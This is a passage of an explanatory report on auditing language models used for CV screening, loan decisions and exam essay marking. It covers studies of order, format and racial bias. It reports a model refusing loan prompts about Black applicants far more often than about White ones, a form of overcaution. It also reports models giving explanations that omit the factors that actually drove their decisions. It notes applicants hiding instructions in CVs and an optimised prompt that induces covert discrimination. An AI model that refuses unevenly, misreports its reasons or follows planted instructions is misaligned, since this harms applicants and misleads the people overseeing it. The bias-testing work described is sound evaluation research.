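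Asking for a score doesn't solve the problem by itself. For a backend engineering job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the CV lost three requirements, yet the model shortlisted every version every time. Roy and colleagues found that a cut-off of 53 best reproduced MiniMax's own pass/fail answers, compared with 56 for Nemotron and 73 for the other two models. An employer using MiniMax would have to choose a stricter cut-off than the model's own and check it against CVs for the job being filled.

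Models can make errors when they fill in checklists, although a recruiter can verify each entry. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but MiniMax detected only 26% of the missing ones, compared with 87% for DeepSeek. A checklist that wrongly shows a qualification as present could mislead a recruiter more than a bare score would, because the recruiter may take the entry as a checked fact. An assessor should also check how the tool handles instructions that applicants hide in their CVs, since models differ widely in how well they resist them.

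### Which CV comes first

When Roy and colleagues showed the models two CVs at once, all four picked the stronger one significantly more often when it was shown second. Nemotron did so 58% more often and DeepSeek 45%. When the stronger CV was shown first, both models chose it less than half the time, though the format allowed ties, so they didn't necessarily choose the weaker one. In rankings of four, the strongest CV did best when it was listed last, and its chances fell the closer it was to the top of the list.

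Other experiments have found the opposite preference. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), 22 models chose between pairs of CVs for 70 professions, and most favoured the first. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that three small, older models favoured the first CV when both candidates were strong and the later one when both were weaker. An employer therefore can't correct for position with a single fixed adjustment.

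Vohra and Ravikiran found a much smaller effect of order in newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two Chinese developers. They chose their main test before collecting data. They had the models rank four applications of varying quality at a time, and pooled the results across hiring, lending and medical triage. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by an average of 0.11 places, or about one place in every nine rankings. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex. Both effects are small, and the difference between them is within the margin of error.

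These results may differ from those of Roy and colleagues partly because the test cases differ. Order probably matters more when candidates are closely matched, and Roy and colleagues used CVs that differed by at most three qualifications, while Vohra and Ravikiran's covered four levels of quality. The studies also used different models. Either way, a small average effect of order across a varied pool doesn't rule out a large effect among applicants near the cut-off.

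An employer can shuffle the CVs, which gives every candidate the same chance of getting the favoured position in the order but doesn't make the tool more accurate. Suppose a model picks the stronger CV in 40 of 100 pairs when it comes first and in 90 when it comes second. With random order, it will pick the stronger CV about 65% of the time. Testing each pair in both orders and sending disagreements to a recruiter is safer but takes more work. In this example, the recruiter would have to review at least 50 of the 100 pairs.

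Such disagreements don't always mean that the candidates are equally good. Yin and colleagues explain why with an example much like this one. A model values candidate A at 7.0 and candidate B at 7.1, and adds 0.2 for whoever is listed first. At minimum randomness, the first CV wins in both orders, so A and B look tied. If the tester increases the randomness so that the first candidate's value shifts by up to 0.4 in either direction, B wins 87.5% of the time when listed first and 37.5% when listed second. The average is 62.5%, so repeated sampling reveals that the model prefers B. In one of their CV comparisons, the model turned out to be 1.5 times as likely to choose one candidate as the other.

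The result of a bias test can also depend on whether the model compares candidates or rates them one by one. In Rozado's experiment, the models chose the candidate with a woman's name in 56.9% of pairs, although each CV appeared equally often under a man's and a woman's name. When the same models rated each CV alone, the difference between men and women almost disappeared. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models for such a reversal between rating and ranking and found none. Still, a provider whose tool compares candidates shouldn't rely on a name test that rated them one by one.

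### Rewording the prompt and rewording the CV

The evidence on prompt wording is more reassuring. Castleman and colleagues repeated their tests with two rewordings of the prompt, one written by a person and one by a language model, and concluded that the results were similar. On average, criterion validity fell by 0.06 with the person's rewording and hardly changed with the model's. GPT-5 scored 0.94 with the original prompt and both rewordings.

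Some individual models changed a lot in ways the averages don't show. Gemma 3 12B had a criterion validity of 0.96 with the original prompt, 0.87 with the machine's rewording and 0.69 with the person's, although all three prompts meant the same thing. Its abstention rate on equal pairs was 37%, 33% and 89% for the same prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent at finding the better candidate, but its abstention rate on equal pairs fell from 95% with the original prompt to 72% with the machine's rewording.

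Vohra and Ravikiran also tried two rewordings of the prompt. With the new wording, Black candidates scored 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but this was because the test had mistakenly paired Black names with weaker applications. On the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points. An assessor who sees a bias appear after a prompt change should first check that the groups still have identical CVs.

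Employers can control the wording of their prompt, but not the wording of applicants' CVs. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) studied what happens when a CV's style changes but its content stays the same. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each CV in five forms: a plain list, a wordier version, a version in paragraphs, a version that reads as if polished by an AI writing tool, and a version with the jumbled layout that often results when software extracts text from a PDF. A program then rejected any version that had lost a fact or gained a skill.

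The models scored each CV separately, so the order of the CVs didn't matter. For each pair of candidates, Chen and Xiao noted who scored higher when both CVs were in the plain form, then checked whether that result changed when both were in another form. The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the result changed.

The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of the pairs with a known order, but 29.6% of its decisions flipped. Mistral 7B ranked 64.4% of the pairs correctly, and 41.4% of its decisions flipped. Qwen2.5 7B's decisions flipped most often when the layout was jumbled (47%), followed by AI polish (40%), and least often when extra words were added (25%).

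These flip rates exaggerate the harm somewhat. About a fifth of the pairs match equally qualified candidates, so neither order is wrong, and in other pairs a flip can correct a mistake. Some scores might change even when a model scores the same CV twice, and Chen and Xiao don't report how often that happens. All the models are small and old by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a tool built on a frontier model would behave.

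In another respect, the test is easier than real hiring, because both candidates in a pair always had résumés in the same style. In real hiring, one applicant may use a writing assistant while another sends a scanned page. If polish or layout affects the scores, it will then change one candidate's score and not the other's.

A keyword search flipped only 4% of its decisions but ranked the stronger candidate higher in fewer than half of the pairs. Stability alone is a poor target because a tool can be consistently wrong.

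Chat models are trained with special markers around each message. When Chen and Xiao added these markers for Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, one of the largest improvements. A programmer at the wholesaler could omit the markers without noticing, because the model would still return plausible scores.

### The cost of covering the variations

Suppose an assessor responds to these results by testing three prompt wordings, the six formats, two orders and 14 jobs. That makes 3 × 6 × 2 × 14 = 504 configurations. Testing each on 200 pairs of CVs takes 100,800 runs.

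Anzenberg and colleagues estimated that judging 1,000 CVs costs $0.80 to $21, depending on the model, so the whole programme would cost about $80 to $2,100 at 2025 prices, or up to twice that because each run involves a pair of CVs. Preparing the CVs takes more effort than running the tests. The 14 jobs need 2,800 pairs, and although a language model can write them, somebody has to check at least a sample. Castleman and colleagues read through 80 of their pairs and removed four with minor errors.

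The count is approximate because order doesn't matter in the four formats that judge one CV at a time, while a ranking of four CVs has 24 possible orders. More importantly, each new kind of variation multiplies the total. The previous section showed that company descriptions can change results. Adding five of them and three batch sizes would raise the total to 7,560 configurations and just over 1.5 million runs. A vendor with thousands of customers could still afford that, but a wholesaler probably couldn't.

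The wholesaler doesn't need most of these tests. It hires for one job, and if it fixes the wording and the format, only the order still varies. Testing 200 pairs in both orders takes 400 runs. A provider can either test many configurations or allow only a few. Roy and colleagues likewise treat readiness as a property of one configuration and advise reassessing it when the model, prompt, format or screening rules change.

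Neither the EU AI Act nor New York's audit law prescribes any of these tests, so providers choose which to run. Even a conscientious provider can only test the variations it thinks of, and a tool that passes in 504 configurations may still fail in another. For example, a popular new CV template might put skills in a side column that the wholesaler's software reads last, or a recruiter might start pasting interview notes under each CV. The tests do show which kinds of change a tool is sensitive to. If jumbled text has already caused trouble, the provider has good reason to check every new template.

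### The average and the worst case

A provider that tests several configurations has to decide which figure to report. Gemma's criterion validity averages 0.84 over the three prompts, but a provider that tested only the original prompt would report 0.96, and a customer who used the human rewording would get 0.69. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) documents the same problem in embedding models, which turn texts into numbers for searching and sorting. Some published scores were near the top of the range that other prompts produced, and others were near the bottom.

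If the prompt is fixed, only the figure for that prompt matters, as with the instructions against bias in the previous section. If customers can edit the prompt, the average describes the typical customer, but applicants to the customer with the worst configuration face the worst case. The technical documentation should report both figures, along with the configuration that produced the worst one, so that customers can avoid it.

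Averages over models and jobs can mislead in the same way. Roy and colleagues summarise their name tests as showing little or no bias, but that summary would be of little use to a hospital that hired surgeons with Nemotron, one of the four models they tested. Nemotron showed 29 significant differences between groups of names associated with race and sex, while the other three models showed none. For one orthopaedic surgeon's CV, Nemotron's median score was 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names.

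When a tool is tested in many configurations, the worst result can understate its accuracy. Suppose a tool finds the better candidate 95% of the time in all 504 configurations. With 200 pairs per configuration, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, and if the errors are independent, the lowest of the 504 results will be around 90% by chance alone. The provider should therefore test the worst configuration again on new pairs. If the second result is near 95%, the first was probably low by chance.

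The worst case also depends on how many configurations the tester tries. A provider that tries 500 will usually find a lower figure than one that tries five, even if its tool is better. Requiring providers to report the worst case without specifying which variations to test would reward those that tested least. To compare two tools, an assessor needs results from the same list of variations, and no official list exists yet for CV screeners.

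## Loan decisions with fair-looking outputs and unstated reasons

Lenders have used statistical scorecards for decades and know how to document them. A lender that uses a language model to approve or refuse applications needs other evidence that the decisions are sound. The lender might show that the model approves Black and White applicants at equal rates on a test set, or keep the explanation the model writes for each decision. Researchers who tested models on loan applications have found weaknesses in both kinds of evidence.

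### What a lender can show for a scorecard

A scorecard awards points for each of its fixed inputs and adds them up, so the lender can name every fact that affects the result. The lender can also compare scores with whether past borrowers repaid. Suppose 8% of those who scored between 600 and 619 defaulted, but only 2% of those who scored between 700 and 719. In that case the score ranks risk sensibly, at least among people who received loans, and the lender can choose a cut-off that keeps its losses acceptable.

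Lenders can also use the points to find the reasons for a refusal, which US law requires them to give. *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes one way to do this. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, as in this invented case.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
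|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Years at current address | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Income | 45 | 47 | 2 |

The refusal letter would list existing debts and length of residence, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why either factor counted against the applicant.

A language model has no points to compare. If it reads applications in the applicants' own words, nobody can list everything that might affect its decision, because even spelling and tone might matter. The lender can run old applications through the model and compare the results with which loans were repaid, but a model can predict repayment well and still treat applicants differently by race.

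### A mortgage test with race as the only difference

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, labelling the applicant Black or White and setting the credit score at 640, 715 or 790. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval or refusal and chose an interest rate between 3% and 10%, in steps of half a percentage point.

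The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. Lowering a White applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have had the same effect. The model also recommended interest rates that were 0.35 percentage points higher on average for Black applicants. If the two rates in each pair never differed by more than one step, the Black applicant got the higher rate in at least 70% of the pairs.

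The gaps were largest for weak applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap was 47 basis points. On an average loan of $334,000, that rate gap adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

Lenders wouldn't normally tell a model the applicant's race, but a name can suggest it. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the race labels with names, the gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 10 basis points in interest rates. All seven other models they tested, from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, recommended higher interest rates for applicants labelled Black. The smallest, Llama 3 8B, approved every application, so a test of approval rates alone would have shown no racial gap.

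Claude 3 Opus failed in a different way. It answered nearly every prompt about a White applicant but only 74% of those about a Black one, even with up to ten attempts at each. It often wrote that it was uncomfortable making a recommendation when the application mentioned race. If the surrounding software treated a missing answer as a denial, Black applicants would be denied loans more often because of the model's caution.

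Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points. Telling it to obey the fair lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. A lender could reasonably adopt the first instruction but would need to test it in its own prompt, because similar instructions in the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks seemed to work until the prompt included company details.

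Bowen and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 approved loans without mentioning race. The interest rates it suggested predicted which borrowers later fell behind, even after accounting for what the real lenders had charged. So the lender could have produced respectable evidence that the model's rates predicted repayment, but that evidence would not have revealed the racial gap.

All eight models date from April 2024 or earlier. The size of the gaps is probably out of date, since Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gaps when they tested newer models on tasks that included lending.

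### Gaps that change with the amount of information

Cook and Kazinnik, in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2024, revised 2025), ran a similar test on five open models that a bank could install on its own computers. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants using statistics from real applications. One prompt gave only the credit score and race. A longer one added income, the loan amount, and the ratios of loan to property value and debt to income. A third version replaced race with a university, either Howard, a historically Black institution, or Brigham Young, where fewer than 1% of students are Black.

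The table shows how much higher the average interest rate was for the Black applicant, or the Howard graduate, in basis points.

| Model | Credit score and race | Full profile and race | Full profile and university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

For comparison, Cook and Kazinnik cite a gap of 6.5 basis points in human lending decisions after accounting for similar facts. With the full profile, four models showed a larger gap when the prompt stated race, and three did when it named a university. The university test isolates race less well because nearly all Brigham Young students belong to the same church, so a model might be responding to religion.

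More information about the applicant did not reliably make the models fairer. The gap nearly vanished for the smaller Llama model and more than doubled for the larger one, while Command R switched from favouring Black applicants to charging them more. As in hiring, results from a short prompt did not hold for a fuller one.

The harm also falls more unevenly than the averages show. Given the full profile, Llama 3.1 70B quoted 163 of the 197 applicants the same rate under either race. Its average gap of 32 basis points came entirely from the other 34, whose rates differed by nearly two percentage points on average.

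The race assigned to the loan officer also affected the result. When the prompt gave only the applicant's credit score and race, Mistral charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than White applicants if told it was a White loan officer, and 37 less if told it was a Black one. With the full profile, it charged Black applicants more in both roles, by 14 basis points as a White officer and 7 as a Black officer. Many developers begin a prompt by giving the model a role, and few would think to test that line for discrimination.

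Cook and Kazinnik doubt that instructions such as "use no bias" solve the problem, since the instructions may hide a bias that remains inside the model. They prefer to edit the model's activations, which reduced the gaps by about a third on average. A hidden bias matters only if something can make it affect decisions again.

### Searching for factors that nobody thought to test

In the tests described so far, a researcher chose which attribute to vary. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that choice in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looking for attributes that affect a model's decisions but don't appear among its stated reasons.

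1. Sort the applications into ten groups of similar ones and take three from each. Give these 30 to a second language model, which suggests attributes that might influence a decision and says how to add or remove each one. It doesn't see any of the tested model's decisions.
2. Drop the attributes that the tested model already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.
3. Have a language model write two versions of each application that differ only in one attribute. Drop the attribute if a further check finds that the edits tend to change other things as well.
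4. Let the tested model reason about both versions and decide. Count the pairs in which the decisions differ, and test whether they lean in one direction.
5. Read the reasoning in those pairs. Keep the attribute only if at most 30% of the answers cite it.

Step 4 uses McNemar's test. Suppose in 1,000 pairs the model approves only the formal version 60 times and only the casual version 20 times. If tone made no difference, the two counts would be about equal. The test statistic is (60 − 20)²/(60 + 20) = 20. For a single attribute, anything above 3.8 is significant at the usual 5% level. But among 100 attributes that had no effect, about five would pass that threshold by chance, so the method divides the 5% by the number of attributes tested. For 100 attributes, this raises the threshold for the test statistic to about 12, which tone still passes.

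Arcuschin and colleagues applied the method to seven models, using 2,500 invented loan applications. Gemma 3 12B and 27B approved formally worded applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than casual ones, and applications in flawless English 3.5 and 4.8 points more often than those with errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a smaller preference for flawless English. The search found neither preference in the other four models.

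In one pair, an applicant with an income of $197,930, a good credit score and few debts wanted to borrow $73,937 for a vacation. In the casual version, the applicant had been "pretty good about handling my money" and wanted to relax and have a great time. Gemma 3 27B rejected the loan and described the vacation as a serious warning sign. In the formal version, the applicant had been "diligently managing" the same finances. The model still described the spending as discretionary, but approved the loan on the stated grounds that the finances outweighed this concern. In pairs where the two decisions differed, only 2.4% of the model's answers cited the tone.

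In this example, only the formal version says that the vacation is for the applicant's family, so the model may have responded to that detail rather than to the formality. The check in step 3 removed 42% of the suggested attributes for faults of this kind, but it didn't catch this pair.

The example about English is clearer. An applicant with a credit score of 584 asked for $3,064 to pay legal expenses. When the application contained grammatical errors, Gemma 3 12B wrote that the score was too low to approve the loan, but it approved the same request in flawless English, citing the small amount and low debts.

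People who write carelessly might also be careless about repaying, so a preference for good English isn't necessarily irrational, and Arcuschin and colleagues don't claim that every factor they find is unfair. But a scorecard developer who wanted to use spelling would have to show that it predicts default and defend a variable that penalises many immigrants. With a language model, spelling can affect the decision without anyone proposing it.

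The search is useful but incomplete. When the researchers told a model to apply particular biases secretly, the search found 85% of them. In five runs on the same loan task, it found a gender preference every time but the preference for good English only four times. It often misses effects smaller than four or five percentage points, and it can't find a bias based on an attribute that the second model never suggests.

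It also deliberately omits any factor mentioned in the tested model's explanations. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics, sometimes only to call them irrelevant, so most race and gender attributes dropped out of its results. An assessor should want lists of both mentioned and unmentioned factors, because openly refusing an applicant over religion is a worse problem than an unstated preference for formal prose.

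### What equal approval rates can hide

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or White. The model passed the usual fairness test, approving 27.27% of the White-name versions and 27.13% of the Black-name versions. Both researchers work at the Bank of England, but the views in the paper are their own.

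Although these rates were nearly equal, the name decided the outcome in 22 pairs of otherwise identical applicants. The model approved only the applicant with the White name in 12 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 10, which shows no sign of a preference between the groups.

Tripathy and Buckmann's larger finding came from comparing the model's activations for the two versions at each layer. The average difference grew from almost nothing to about 1,200 at the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 at the last. Even at its peak, it was only about 1% of the size of the activations. The model evidently keeps information associated with race almost to the last layer and then suppresses it.

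To test whether this information could affect decisions, the researchers added it back artificially. They replaced h, the list of activations at one layer, with h′ = h + αμ, where μ is the average difference in activations between Black-name and White-name versions and α sets the strength. They applied this to 32 White-name applications that the model had approved. At α = 40, almost all the approvals turned into refusals when the change was made at some of the middle layers. Pushing Black-name applications the opposite way had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5 14B, the Black-name decisions were easier to change.

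This doesn't mean that Black applicants would do worse under the tested prompt, because replacing a White name with a Black one corresponds roughly to α = 1, where approval rates were the same. An α of 40 exaggerates the difference more than any real application would. Tripathy and Buckmann also tested differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were much smaller to begin with, so a random push of equal size would have been a stricter comparison.

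Their experiment with prompts is more relevant to lenders. They had another language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names without mentioning race. The most effective was to favour applicants whose presentation, including their name, suggested social credibility. On 500 new pairs, the underwriting model approved 37.6% of White-name applications and 10.0% of Black-name ones. Another instruction was to look for applicants with a professional pedigree. It didn't mention names, and the approval rates were 15.6% for White names and 7.8% for Black names.

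An attacker found these prompts by optimising for discrimination, so they don't show how often an ordinary prompt would have this effect. But a manager could write a prompt like the one about pedigree in good faith, much as the wholesaler's manager asked for people who fit in quickly. The lender's earlier bias test would then no longer apply.

Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators require vendors to test a model's internal representations as well as its decisions. Such testing could show an assessor that a model's fairness is fragile, but it would make a poor pass-or-fail test because all three models they examined had the internal difference, and a model can hardly process names without representing which groups use them. A lender that rents a closed model also can't inspect its activations. Repeating the paired test after every change to the prompt is easier, and it measures what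 happens to applicants.

### Explanations and the American duty to give reasons

A model's written explanations may not satisfy a lender's duty to give reasons. When Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate, it replied that it relied on objective criteria, but its recommendations show that such assurances are unreliable.

Explanations of individual decisions are more specific but can also mislead. In another pair from Arcuschin and colleagues, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, and its explanation cited suspected fraud because janitors earn much less. When the application described him as African American, the model approved the loan, and its explanation cited his strong income. As in the hiring experiment, neither explanation looks suspicious until someone compares the two.

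The CFPB commentary requires the reasons in a refusal letter to accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". In a scoring system, the reasons must come from the scored factors. In what the commentary calls a judgmental system, they must come from the parts of the record that the person making the decision reviewed. A language model fits neither description well, since nobody assigned points to the factors or reviewed the record.

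The letter to the applicant whose application had grammatical errors would probably cite the credit score. The lender could argue that this is accurate, because the model did consider the score and 584 is low. The applicant could answer that the model accepted an application with the same score in better English, and that the commentary doesn't let a lender with a scoring system leave out a principal reason. The applicant seems to have the better argument, but would need to know about the version in better English to make it.

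CFPB (2023) gave more specific guidance, stating that lenders that use AI may not choose reasons from a sample checklist when those aren't the real ones. On 12 May 2025, the agency withdrew that document and an earlier one on complex algorithms, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the commentary still requires accurate reasons.

In April 2026, the agency made a change that matters more for tests of equal outcomes. It removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice, such as marking down poor English, harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). It is unclear whether courts will agree with the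 agency, according to the law firm alert *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026).

If they do, unequal approval rates alone will no longer put a lender in breach of that Act, and lenders will have less reason to look for them. Treating two applicants differently because of race remains illegal, so paired tests still matter legally. Other laws, such as the Fair Housing Act, also apply to mortgages.

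From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers the data it used to refuse a loan and let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's new rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection too, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The right to correct errors would help an applicant whose file contained the wrong income. But an applicant who received a copy of the original letter, with every figure correct, still wouldn't learn that its tone had affected the decision.

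### Reasons for refusal in the European Union

Several laws give European borrowers a right to an explanation, but they generally have to ask for it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can demand meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough.

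A newer directive on consumer credit, due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers assessments that involve automated processing even if a person makes the final decision. A borrower can ask for a clear explanation, respond to it and have a person review the result. The directive doesn't cover mortgages, which have separate rules.

From December 2027, credit tools built on general models will have to go through the AI Act's internal control procedure. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't specify how a provider should check that an explanation is true. A file showing equal approval rates and a thousand sensible explanations could look complete to a colleague reviewing it, even if spelling had decided some of the cases.

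A better method follows the court's suggestion that a lender might explain a decision by saying how far different data would have changed the result. With a language model, the lender can rerun a refused application, changing one thing at a time. Suppose the model approves it in 9 of 10 runs with lower debts, 2 of 10 with a longer time at the address, and 6 of 10 with corrected grammar. The lender can then name debts as the main reason, and it has also learned that bad grammar lowers an applicant's chance of approval.

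This resembles the American method for scorecards, but it uses reruns instead of points. It takes perhaps a hundred requests per refusal, a small expense compared with the value of a mortgage. It can miss factors that matter only in combination, and the lender still has to think of each change to test, such as correcting the grammar. An automated search like the one by Arcuschin and colleagues could suggest what to vary.

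### How far lenders use language models

Few lenders appear to let a language model make the decision by itself. Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that this isn't standard practice, and Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf model for mortgage underwriting. In May 2026, Tripathy and Buckmann wrote that language models were still not standard for stand-alone credit scoring, because they usually predict less well than established methods on tabular data. The experiments are therefore better read as warnings about what could happen than as estimates of current discrimination.

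Recent public figures on how many lenders use language models for credit decisions are hard to find. Bowen and colleagues cite surveys by the Bank of England and McKinsey in which 75–80% of firms used AI, but that figure includes uses such as fraud detection and customer service.

Lenders are more likely to use a language model to extract information from documents and then feed it into a conventional model. Tripathy and Buckmann report growing research interest in combining the two, and lenders already look beyond the traditional variables. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in underwriting can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Language models make such records cheaper to process, especially when they arrive as letters and scanned statements.

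Having a model read loan documents is safer than having it decide loans if it only copies figures from a payslip, because anyone can check them against the original. The risk is higher when the model has to judge. Suppose it reads an applicant's letter and rates the stability of their employment from 1 to 5, and the rating becomes the thirteenth field of the scorecard. The lender can still publish the points for every field and the default rate for each score band. If the rating leads to a refusal, the lender can truthfully cite employment stability without explaining why the model gave that rating.

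If casual wording in a rejected applicant's letter lowered the model's rating by a point, the applicant lost the loan partly because of their writing style, and the scorecard's documentation won't show it. To detect this, an assessor would need to run pairs of letters that differ only in tone through the model that produces the rating, using the lender's actual prompt. Even thorough testing of the scorecard alone would miss the problem, because the scorecard receives only the rating, not the letter.

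## Essay grading in school examinations

Examination boards can check their decisions more easily than lenders or employers can, because they keep the essays and can have any of them marked again. Lenders and employers rarely learn how the people they turned away would have performed. Large testing programmes have long checked their human markers by having essays re-marked, and the same methods can test a language model.

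The EU AI Act will require providers of essay-marking systems to assess them under internal control. It doesn't specify how closely a system's marks must match a teacher's, but the testing industry has a convention for this.

### Reliability, validity and double marking

Marks are reliable if they stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as who marks the essay. They are valid if they measure what the exam is meant to measure. A program that awarded one mark for every 50 words would be perfectly reliable, but it wouldn't measure writing ability.

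Such a program might still agree fairly well with teachers. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between human marks and essay length in a large collection of American school essays, but only 0.47 for the best language model tested. Agreement with human markers is therefore evidence of validity only if the humans reward the right things.

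Estonia uses double marking for the essay at the end of upper secondary school, meaning that two people mark each essay independently. The student gets the average of the two marks, and a third person reads the essay if the marks differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third reading, according to Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*. Of the 96 students who appealed that year, 60% got a higher mark. The error rate across all essays is surely much lower, because students who appeal usually have some reason to. Even so, human markers make mistakes, so a machine marker doesn't have to be perfect to match them.

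### Quadratic weighted kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of essays that get identical marks from both markers. It treats a gap of one point like a gap of five, and it looks good whenever most essays get the same middling mark. Quadratic weighted kappa deals with both problems:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that the human gave mark i and the machine gave mark j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the machine assigned the same set of marks at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

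Suppose a human and a machine mark 100 essays from 1 to 3.

| | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Machine: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 1 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Human: 2 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Human: 3 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

The marks differ by one point on 20 essays, so the upper sum is 20 × 1 = 20. The lower sum uses the counts expected by chance. The human gave 25 essays a 1 and the machine gave 25 essays a 3, so 25 × 25/100 = 6.25 essays would fall in the top right cell by chance. Over the whole table, we would expect 50 gaps of one point and 12.5 gaps of two points, so the lower sum is 50 × 1 + 12.5 × 4 = 100. Kappa is 1 − 20/100, or 0.80.

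If the machine instead agreed on 84 essays, missed by one point on 12 and missed by two points on 4, with the total number of essays at each mark unchanged, exact agreement would rise from 80% to 84%. But kappa would fall to 0.72, because a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error.

By industry convention, agreement between the machine and a human grader, measured by kappa, may be at most 0.10 lower than agreement between two human graders. ACT (2023), an American testing organisation, reported that its own scoring engine met this standard for 92% of the combinations of essay task and criterion it checked.

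A machine can meet the standard and fail badly on one kind of essay. Suppose 980 of 1,000 test essays follow the pattern in the table, and the other 20 are written as dialogues. The human gives every dialogue a 3 and the machine gives every one a 1. Kappa falls only from 0.80 to 0.73. If the kappa between two humans is 0.80, the machine passes. In an exam with 50,000 candidates and the same share of dialogues, it would give the lowest mark to 1,000 students who deserved the highest.

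A separate kappa for the dialogues wouldn't help much either, because all 20 have the same human mark, so there is no variation to correlate. The average gap of two points would show the problem immediately, but only if somebody thought to sort the essays by form.

### A national trial in Estonia

Karjus and colleagues tested language models on essays from Estonia's 2024 trial of a computer-based exam, 781 from ninth-grade students and 764 from twelfth-graders. Two people had marked each essay on nine criteria, giving 0 to 3 points for each, for a maximum of 27. The models received the official criteria but no marked examples, and processed each essay nine times, once per criterion.

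In the table, the human range runs from the total of the lower human mark on each criterion to the total of the higher one.

| Grade and model | Average difference from human marks | Average size of error | Totals within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th, o4-mini | 0.0 | 2.7 | 68% |
| 9th, GPT-4o | +0.5 | 2.7 | 67% |
| 9th, GPT-4.1 | +1.7 | 2.9 | 64% |
| 9th, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.1 | 3.0 | 61% |
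| 9th, Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.7 | 4.2 | 46% |
| 12th, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.7 | 3.4 | 55% |
| 12th, GPT-4.1 | +4.7 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 12th, GPT-4.1, told to be stricter | +4.3 | 4.7 | 39% |

The paper concludes that the models performed comparably to human markers, which is fair only for the better models on the ninth-grade essays. It also concludes that the models always stayed within the human range, which contradicts these figures.

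The difference between the two year groups is the most useful result for an assessor. GPT-4.1 scored ninth-graders somewhat too high, but it gave twelfth-graders about a third more points than the human markers did. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the younger students too low and the older ones too high. The criteria for the two exams are similar, so a board might reasonably have tested a model on one and used it for both. Telling GPT-4.1 to be stricter hardly helped. Since nearly all of its errors were in the students' favour, the board could subtract a fixed number of points, but it would need marked twelfth-grade essays to know how many.

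The researchers also trained purpose-built programs on the human marks for the five criteria that concern language and form. These programs used measurements such as the number of missing commas or the variety of the vocabulary. They matched or beat the language models, most clearly on punctuation and spelling, although they had the advantage of giving fractional marks.

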